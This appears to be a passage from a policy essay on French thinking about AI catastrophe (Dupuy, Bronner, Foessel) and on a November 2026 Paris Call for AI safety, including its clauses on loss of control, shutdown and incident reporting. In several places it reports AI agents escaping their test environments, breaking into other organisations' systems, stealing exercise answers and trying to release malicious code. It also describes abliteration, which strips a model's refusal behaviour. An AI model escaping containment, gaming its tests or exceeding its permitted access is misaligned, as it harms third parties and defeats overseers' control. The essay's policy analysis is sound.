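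Some of Dupuy's ideas apply easily to AI. He maintains that a weapon is not neutral and that whether it does good or evil does not depend on its user's intentions, which contradicts Luc Julia's comparison of AI with a hammer. The agents that got out of their test environments in 2026 are a counterpart to the near misses. On Dupuy's theory, such incidents should do more than any report to make people believe in the danger, and the heads of several AI companies did call for a slowdown that September. But LeCun saw the same incidents only as evidence of badly built test environments.

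Dupuy and Grinbaum also proposed a method they called ongoing normative assessment. Society should keep revising its picture of the future and the standards by which it judges that picture, because each new forecast changes what people do. For AI, this would mean frequent reviews of what models can do and what people are willing to let them do. The AI Commission's proposal for regular reviews of its measures was a modest step in that direction.

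Their example was the head of the London police, John Stevens, who said in March 2004 that a terrorist attack was inevitable and that his job was to make sure it did not happen. That is a sensible attitude for a police chief. When bombers killed 52 people in London sixteen months later, the police studied the attack and changed their methods, which nobody could do after an extinction.

Warnings about AI can also hasten the disaster, a difficulty with no close parallel in Anders's parable. Noah's listeners could not make the flood come sooner, but people who hear that superhuman AI is inevitable may decide to build it before somebody else does, as Sam Altman did before OpenAI existed. In Dupuy's terms, this is a dangerous fixed point, because the prediction leads people to work toward the outcome it describes. To avoid this, a doomsayer has to present the disaster as certain if development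 continues while insisting that people can stop development, which brings back the branching future.

### Precaution and expected value

In France, people who want the state to act on an uncertain danger usually appeal to the precautionary principle, as the counter-report did. Dupuy thinks the principle is badly conceived. He and Grinbaum quote the version in the Barnier law of 1995, under which a lack of scientific certainty must not delay "effective and proportionate" measures against grave and irreversible damage to the environment "at an economically acceptable cost". They ask how anyone can make a measure proportionate to damage of unknown size.

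They also object that the principle treats uncertainty as a gap in knowledge that more research will fill. Research sometimes reveals new complications instead. A complex system may also show no sign of trouble until it is close to a threshold and then change abruptly, so the alarm comes too late. AI agents that learn to copy themselves could behave this way.

France added the precautionary principle to its constitution in 2005, three years after Dupuy's book. Article 5 of the Charter for the Environment does not mention economically acceptable cost. The measures it requires are provisional, which answers part of the criticism because officials can change them as they learn more. The Charter covers only the environment, but a law that extended its duties to AI would require tests and temporary limits. That would give officials clearer instructions than Dupuy's theory, which is about what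 they should believe.

Expected-value arguments differ from both because they multiply the size of a disaster by its probability. If new evidence cut the risk of extinction from 1 percent to one in a million, the expected deaths among people now alive would fall from 80 million to 8,000, and a government might reasonably move its money elsewhere. Dupuy won't do this calculation because he thinks probabilities have no meaning for an event that can happen only once. He would concentrate on the worst outcome, however likely it is.

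By refusing to assign probabilities, Dupuy avoids invented numbers, which are a real weakness of the expected-value argument. But he also cannot respond when the evidence improves, or choose between dangers. Nuclear war, an engineered pandemic and a runaway AI could each be the worst outcome, and a government that treated all three as certain would still have to decide how to divide its budget among them.

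Dupuy has another reason for distrusting calculation, which he takes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. Someone who bets on black when two thirds of the balls in an urn are black has bet well, even if a white ball comes out. Dupuy thinks moral judgment, by contrast, depends on the outcome. People judge a drunk driver who kills a child more harshly than one who meets nobody on the way home, although both took the same risk. He thinks humanity's choice of technology will be judged in this way, and that people should act now so that their descendants can never say "too late". But the example also suggests that a company that risked everyone's life without causing a disaster would deserve little blame. An expected-value theorist can condemn both drivers, and the company, for the risk they took.

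Dupuy's reason for avoiding extinction concerns people alive today. He argues that if nobody came after them, everything human beings have ever done would lose its meaning. Many expected-value arguments for reducing extinction risk count future generations, as longtermists do, but Dupuy finds it impossible to take a personal interest in people who exist only as a possibility. He calls the concern for future generations written into France's Constitution a refuge for lazy minds. A French minister who finds longtermism foreign or fanatical could accept Dupuy's argument without counting any future lives.

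### Bronner, Foessel and other critics

The sociologist Gérald Bronner, who led a commission on online misinformation for Macron in 2021, is among the sharpest French critics of this way of thinking. In *La Planète des hommes* (2014), he attacked Jonas's reliance on fear. He argued that people who look only at the worst a technology might do overlook the harm of going without it, and that humanity may one day need that technology to survive.

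Bronner's argument is strong against a permanent ban but weaker against a delay. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs strikes about once in 100 million years, so waiting ten years for a technology that could stop it adds a risk of about one in ten million. Disease is a better example for his argument. It kills tens of millions of people every year, and if AI speeds up medicine, even a short delay means more deaths. Jonas's rule gives no way to weigh those deaths against a small chance of extinction.

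Michaël Foessel, a philosopher at the École polytechnique, objected in *Après la fin du monde* (2012) that people who think constantly about the apocalypse reduce politics to keeping the species alive. They stop asking what kind of world is worth preserving, and by treating the future as closed, they leave little room for anything new. The objection has some force against a theory that tells people to regard disaster as fate, but Dupuy cares about more than survival. In *Ce ne sera pas un bang, mais un long gémissement* (2022), he suggests that a long downward spiral may be more frightening than one great catastrophe, because people can adapt to extreme misery and oppression. A world in which people survived but slowly handed every important decision to machines would fit that description and count as an existential catastrophe.

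Other critics doubt that the method would move people to act. Shores (2022), in *Diabolical Diagramming*, reports the political scientist Benoît Pelopidas's objection that people may need to have lived through a severe catastrophe before they can fear one enough, which is what Dupuy wants to spare them. Shores adds that Dupuy needs people to agree on the future they want to avoid and to coordinate their actions, while those who profit from the present course have good reason to refuse. He was writing about oil companies, but AI developers and their investors are in a similar position. Shores prefers a branching picture of time, in which the weaker side can fight because nobody has won yet. A campaign group such as Pause IA would probably recruit more volunteers with that picture than with Dupuy's.

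In 2015 Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of 127 articles on frightening messages, such as those used in public-health campaigns. They found that these messages change behavior on average, and work better when they also tell people how to avoid the danger. Dupuy is right that fear can motivate people, but a prophet who calls disaster inevitable risks leaving out what they can do to prevent it. Anders's Noah avoids this mistake because the carpenter can help him build the ark.

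In a letter printed by Inference (2018), a reader objected that Dupuy, like Schelling, assumes that human affairs are rational. This is a fair criticism of the game theory, since real leaders panic and misread signals. It is less fair to Dupuy's work as a whole, since his book on nuclear war describes leaders in an escalating crisis as marionettes, driven by forces of their own making.

Dupuy's nuclear examples also show how assuming the worst can bring it about. He reports that Russia treats any missile flying towards its territory as a nuclear attack, because nobody can tell what a missile carries until it lands, and that its doctrine allows it to launch its own missiles first. Similarly, a government that assumes a rival is about to build an all-powerful AI may hurry to build one first, or attack the rival's data centers. Preparing for an earthquake is different, because building stronger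 houses does not make an earthquake more likely.

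## The Paris Call for AI safety and security of November 2026

Dupuy expected near misses to do more than reports to make leaders believe in a catastrophe, and French diplomacy in 2026 partly supports his view. In July, AI agents got out of their test environments and broke into other organizations' computers. On 9 November, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, Macron held a meeting on AI safety, at the Élysée and by video, with about 50 heads of government, company heads and researchers. The meeting produced a declaration, the Paris Call, in which governments and AI companies promise to prepare for several risks, including loss of control. Macron wrote that day that AI was advancing very quickly and that "this poses real risks to our collective security", in the translation published in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*.

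### From April to November

French officials had begun working on AI safety again before the summer. At a meeting on 1 April, Macron and the Japanese prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed the need for deeper cooperation on safety and security risks from AI models, according to Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026). France also held the G7 presidency, and CeSIA saw a meeting of digital ministers in Paris on 29 May as an opportunity. On 17 June the G7 leaders were due to have lunch with company heads at Evian. The lunch was titled "Ensuring a safe, fast and efficient deployment of artificial intelligence" (University of Toronto, 2026), which made safety one of three qualities of a technology that the leaders wanted to spread.

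The July incidents made the subject more urgent. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, gave the fullest official account of the French reaction in an article for the journal *Le Grand Continent*, *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Between 9 and 13 July, OpenAI models got around barriers meant to keep them off the internet and entered Hugging Face to steal the answers to their assigned exercise. Versions of Anthropic's Claude, which were also supposed to have no internet access, entered a company's systems without permission and tried to release malicious code under false identities.

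Barrot concluded that models can act outside the limits their designers set, and that when they do, they are "une menace bien réelle" (a very real threat). He added that it would be naive to think governments knew about every such incident.

In September, France used its presidency of the United Nations Security Council to call a meeting on AI on the 23rd. By then the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all called for a slowdown. FrenchWeb's *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table* (2026) reported that the Council heard the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Altman came to New York, while Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face spoke by video. According to Developpez's *« Pour le bien de l'humanité »*, Amodei told the Council that badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. French organizers had kept that subject off the program of the Paris summit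 nineteen months earlier.

France was less forthcoming about a text that other governments had published two days earlier. The Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, had led a call for the most advanced AI to stay under human direction, supervision and control. Ursula von der Leyen and the leaders of more than 20 countries, including Germany, Spain, Canada and the Netherlands, joined it. They wanted safety tests before release, independent evaluations and a study of an international oversight mechanism. France did not sign at the launch, and Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that the minister for AI, Anne Le Hénanff, had not commented. The magazine rightly warned against reading the missing signature as opposition, since Japan, Britain and India had not signed either. France was about to chair its own meeting and may simply have preferred to lead. The Paris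 Call credits a "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", apparently the Finnish text, with helping to prepare the ground.

On 14 October Macron devoted an entire defence council, the closed meeting where the president decides military and security matters, to AI. Loupia (2026), in *Emmanuel Macron place l'IA au rang du nucléaire et de l'espace*, pointed out that French companies' own security duties depended on a cybersecurity law that the National Assembly had not yet debated in full session, almost two years after the European deadline. Three weeks later, Intelligence Online's *Raout élyséen sur la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026) announced the November meeting as part of an Élysée initiative called Global Tech Thinkers.

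### What the signatories promised

The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) has three parts. In the first, governments, researchers and developers commit to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework will focus on misuse, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on "risks arising from growing autonomy or model misalignment, including loss of control". Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to build a public repository for them. Companies currently report their tests in different ways, which makes models hard to compare.

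In the second part, on responsibility, developers promise to disclose what their models can do, where they fail and which risks are known. They also promise mechanisms to "shut down model operations within their control", which are to cover training and internal company use as well as products on sale.

That last promise departs from Macron's 2023 position that Europe should regulate the uses of AI, not the technology itself. The models that broke into Hugging Face in July were being tested, so a rule about uses would not have covered them.

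The words "within their control" limit the promise where it matters most. A developer can stop a model on its own servers, but not one that has copied itself to somebody else's computer or that the developer has published for anyone to download. A shutdown mechanism can prevent a loss of control if people use it early enough, but it is of little help afterwards.

A separate, softer clause covers open models. Developers "acknowledge" the risk that users will remove a model's safeguards, for instance by abliteration, which finds and deletes the internal pattern associated with refusing a request, but they do not promise to prevent it. They also insist on keeping the benefits of open models for research and innovation. In 2025, Bouverot had based her case for a French third way on open models, and neither she nor the deputies questioning her discussed this risk.

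Outside testing comes with more conditions. Developers will support independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test a model before release could argue that continuing to refuse is consistent with its existing practices.

The signatories are firmer about standards. They promise to comply strictly with those that "competent national authorities" establish or recognize, under those authorities' supervision. The strength of this promise depends on the authority. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the American government did not sign. The AI Act applies to them when they sell in Europe, but it already did before the meeting.

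In the third part, the signatories commit to sharing information, reporting incidents and building early-warning systems. They want to agree on how to classify incidents, and to share information about serious cyberattacks, "AI control incidents" and warning signs of serious harm. A company that caught an agent copying itself to an outside server, for example, could alert its competitors before their agents did the same. As for an institution to do this work, they agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

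Governments promise confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without legal or professional retaliation. This could be one of the more useful clauses, because the first people to notice a model behaving strangely usually work for the company that made it, and inspectors can't ask about an incident they haven't heard of. However, the promise has no deadline, and each government would probably have to change its employment or secrecy law to keep it.

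### Two lists of signatories

The Canadian and Dutch governments published different lists of signatories. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, while the Government.nl page, dated the following day, lists nine of each.

| | On both lists | Canadian list only | Dutch list only |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Netherlands, Norway | | United Kingdom, Japan, Sierra Leone |
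| Companies | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Black Forest Labs, Domyn | Sakana AI | |
| Civil society and research | | LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect, Ifri | |

According to a note on the Canadian page, the declaration is open to new endorsements and the list is being updated, which probably explains the three extra countries. New endorsements don't explain why the Japanese company Sakana AI is missing from the later list, which is as likely to be a clerical error as a withdrawal. Press reports, such as Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı*, repeated the Canadian list. It is certain enough that the six states and nine companies on both lists signed, and the other three states very likely did too.

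The Canadian and French copies also differ in wording. The French copy, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", as does the Dutch text. The Canadian copy, which went online about an hour before the French one, lacks the words "and verification". Somebody evidently added them at a late stage, without adding a procedure for checking that promises are kept.

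If the Dutch list is right, the British signature is the most interesting, because Britain refused to sign in 2025. ITPro's *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement* attributes that refusal to concerns about governance and national security. The 2026 text deals with both. According to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026), Britain now wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

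The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, nevertheless took part in the discussion. xAI is not listed among the signatories or the non-signatories, although Elon Musk had supported the call for a slowdown. Worry about AI does not seem to explain which companies signed, since the head of Google's main AI laboratory signed the extinction statement, while Mensch, who signed the Paris Call, has ridiculed such warnings.

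Without the United States and China, the list includes the home governments of only a few frontier developers. An earlier French text is a mildly hopeful precedent. In November 2018 Macron launched a Paris Call on security in cyberspace, which was also voluntary and open to companies. The United States joined three years later, under a different president, but a delay of that length would matter more in AI because the field changes quickly.

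### Mistral AI and its chief executive

Heads of companies signed the call for their firms, so Arthur Mensch presumably signed for Mistral AI. In February he had dismissed Altman's and Amodei's warnings about extreme risks. Their companies also signed the call, which gives biological weapons and loss of control "particular focus".

The signature is easier to reconcile with what he said in September, when he accused competitors of negligence and argued that companies need systems to contain their agents. Someone who sees a badly contained agent as an ordinary engineering failure can promise a shutdown mechanism without believing that AI could cause human extinction, which the signatories never mention. Much of the text also suits Mistral AI, which publishes open models that the declaration protects. The company has complained about unsuitable rules, and the signatories want a "clear, understandable,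 and predictable regulatory framework".

Mistral AI had already signed a similar pledge, the Seoul commitments of 2024, and as far as Wildeford could find, it missed the deadline for publishing its safety framework. Its promise of November 2026 is therefore poor evidence of what it will do or of what Mensch believes. But he will find it harder to repeat the accusation of "marketing de la peur" about incident reporting and outside tests, since he has now asked for both.

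### CeSIA's objection

Stanciuc reports that CeSIA found the declaration weak, and notes that it sets no shared limits on risk. Such a limit might bar anyone from releasing a model that gives a novice real help in making a pathogen, or require a developer to stop training once a model can copy itself and resist deletion. The signatories agree to measure such abilities together, but not on what result would require anyone to stop.

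CeSIA had made a similar complaint about the AI Act in *Attachez vos ceintures*, which pointed out that a pressure cooker or a bag of cement needs a certificate from an independent body before anyone can sell it in Europe. The developer of a powerful model, by contrast, assesses itself against thresholds of acceptable risk that it chose. The Paris Call might let more outsiders see the tests, but each company would still choose its own thresholds.

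One argument in Barrot's article, published ten days before the meeting, supports CeSIA. He stressed that the July accidents happened even though OpenAI and Anthropic had already committed to making their models more secure. If those commitments did not prevent the accidents, new ones from the same companies need something more to work better, such as a deadline, an inspector or a penalty, and the declaration includes none of these.

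No French official seems to have answered CeSIA directly. Barrot came closest when he described the Security Council session as the first stage of an international effort that would take time but was irreversible. There is a reasonable case for this patience, because governments need common tests for a dangerous ability before they can enforce a limit on it. A demand for binding limits might also have kept OpenAI and Microsoft away, and a stricter text without them would have covered less of frontier AI development.

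Whether the patience is justified will depend on follow-up, and the French record on follow-up is weak. The hosts of the Paris summit dropped the planned review of the Seoul commitments. The Paris Call sets no date for a review.

French organizations that worry about AI disagreed about whether to support the text. SaferAI signed, according to the Prime Minister of Canada, although two of its staff had called the 2025 summit a setback. Bengio's organization LawZero also signed. CeSIA and Pause IA are on neither list. The split may reflect tactics more than different views of how dangerous AI is, since signing keeps an organization's seat at the next meeting, while staying outside lets it speak more freely about what is missing.

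### A reversal, or a return to Bletchley Park

The official texts that France wrote or endorsed can be compared on two points.

| Text | Losing control of AI | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Unintended problems of control, with "catastrophic" harm possible | Absent |
| AI Commission report, March 2024 | "Critical emergent behavior", without an explanation | Present, as a hypothetical risk |
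| Declaration of the Paris summit, February 2025 | Absent | Absent |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | "Loss of control", "AI control incidents" and means of shutdown | Absent |

The Paris Call does not change the French position on extinction. It contains neither the word "extinction" nor "existential", and the worst outcomes it covers are "large-scale damages" and "cascading systemic risks". This is milder than the language France accepted at Bletchley Park. Only the AI Commission discussed extinction, and it did so to say that the risk should not dominate policy.

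The French government's position on loss of control has changed greatly since 2025. Bouverot said before the Paris summit that year that there was "no evidence of that risk today", while Barrot wrote in October 2026 of a very real threat. Her statement was about the systems of early 2025, so the two do not strictly contradict each other, but the government has plainly stopped relying on hers. The signatories of the Call credit the Seoul commitments, the Evian meeting and the Security Council session with laying groundwork for cooperation. Leaders at the 2025 Paris summit had only "noted" the Seoul commitments, and the signatories leave that summit out of their list.

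Macron did not present any of this as a change of mind. In his post, which Stanciuc reproduces in full, he wrote "On l'a déjà vu" (we have already seen it), basing his warning on past events rather than a forecast about smarter machines. This is consistent with skepticism that asks for evidence first. Someone who said in 2024 that the AI of the time was harmless, then watched agents break into real companies in 2026, ought to say something different now. Bouverot does not appear to have commented publicly on the new position.

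A less flattering explanation is that the subject had become politically useful. By September the American companies were asking for rules, more than 20 governments had signed a text led by Finland, and France risked looking like a bystander. By holding the meeting, Macron put Paris back at the centre of a discussion in which it had lost influence. Both explanations could be true, and the meeting with Takaichi in April is modest evidence that French interest was more than a response to the subject's popularity that autumn.

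The signatories' stated ambition is "to lay the necessary foundations for safe adoption", and they want independent evaluation to create trust and spread the technology. The AI Commission and the organizers of the 2025 summit had given similar reasons for safety. The French title, *Appel de Paris pour la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* (Élysée, 2026), uses only the word "sécurité", which covers both accidents and attacks. Officials could therefore take up the subject without borrowing the English term "AI safety" and its associations.

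French law has changed less than French diplomacy. The government had backed the delay to the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, and the cybersecurity bill was still awaiting debate a month before the meeting. Macron's last term ends in May 2027, and a voluntary declaration does not bind his successor.

No prominent French skeptic seems to have attacked the Paris Call. LeCun had blamed the summer's incidents on badly designed test environments, and the declaration's promise to contain and shut down models roughly follows from that diagnosis. The declaration doesn't require anyone to concede that AI could end humanity, so skeptics had little to object to.

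### Children, and competitiveness

The day after the meeting, the Élysée turned to harms that were already visible. It received *Protéger sans empêcher* ("Protecting without preventing"), a report on generative AI and vulnerability by nine experts led by the AI researcher Serena Villata and the psychiatrists Raphaël Gaillard and Amine Benyamina. The report covers how generative AI products affect the people who use them. The Élysée's *Remise du rapport de la Commission d'experts « IA générative et vulnérabilités »* (2026) describes 55 hearings and 18 recommendations about chatbots, AI companions and toys that contain AI, in a country with 33 million users of generative AI. The experts had started work well before November, and their report did not prompt the Paris Call.

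That evening the Élysée published its *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (2026), a charter of commitments to make AI safer for children. Euronews' *Macron veut interdire l'IA lorsqu'elle menace la santé mentale des enfants* (2026) reported that the president wanted to ban AI where it threatens children's mental health. He did not use the word "ban" in his post about frontier models. He still used stronger language about present harms, even in the week when he came closest to the views of people who warn of extreme ones.

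On 2 December, 23 days after the Paris Call, the Élysée published another text with nearly the same name, *Paris call for European technological and industrial leadership and competitiveness* (2026). The same day, it published *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), which announced a public-private initiative to advance European research in sovereign AI. Macron was hosting a "Tech Creators" summit that day. The two texts share the themes of his speeches since 2018.

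A government can sincerely want both safer AI and more European AI, and France would have more influence over safety standards if it had a leading laboratory. The two aims would conflict if a European developer had to hold back a model for safety reasons while its American rivals went ahead. Neither Macron's statement of 9 November nor the declaration specifies which aim comes first in that case.
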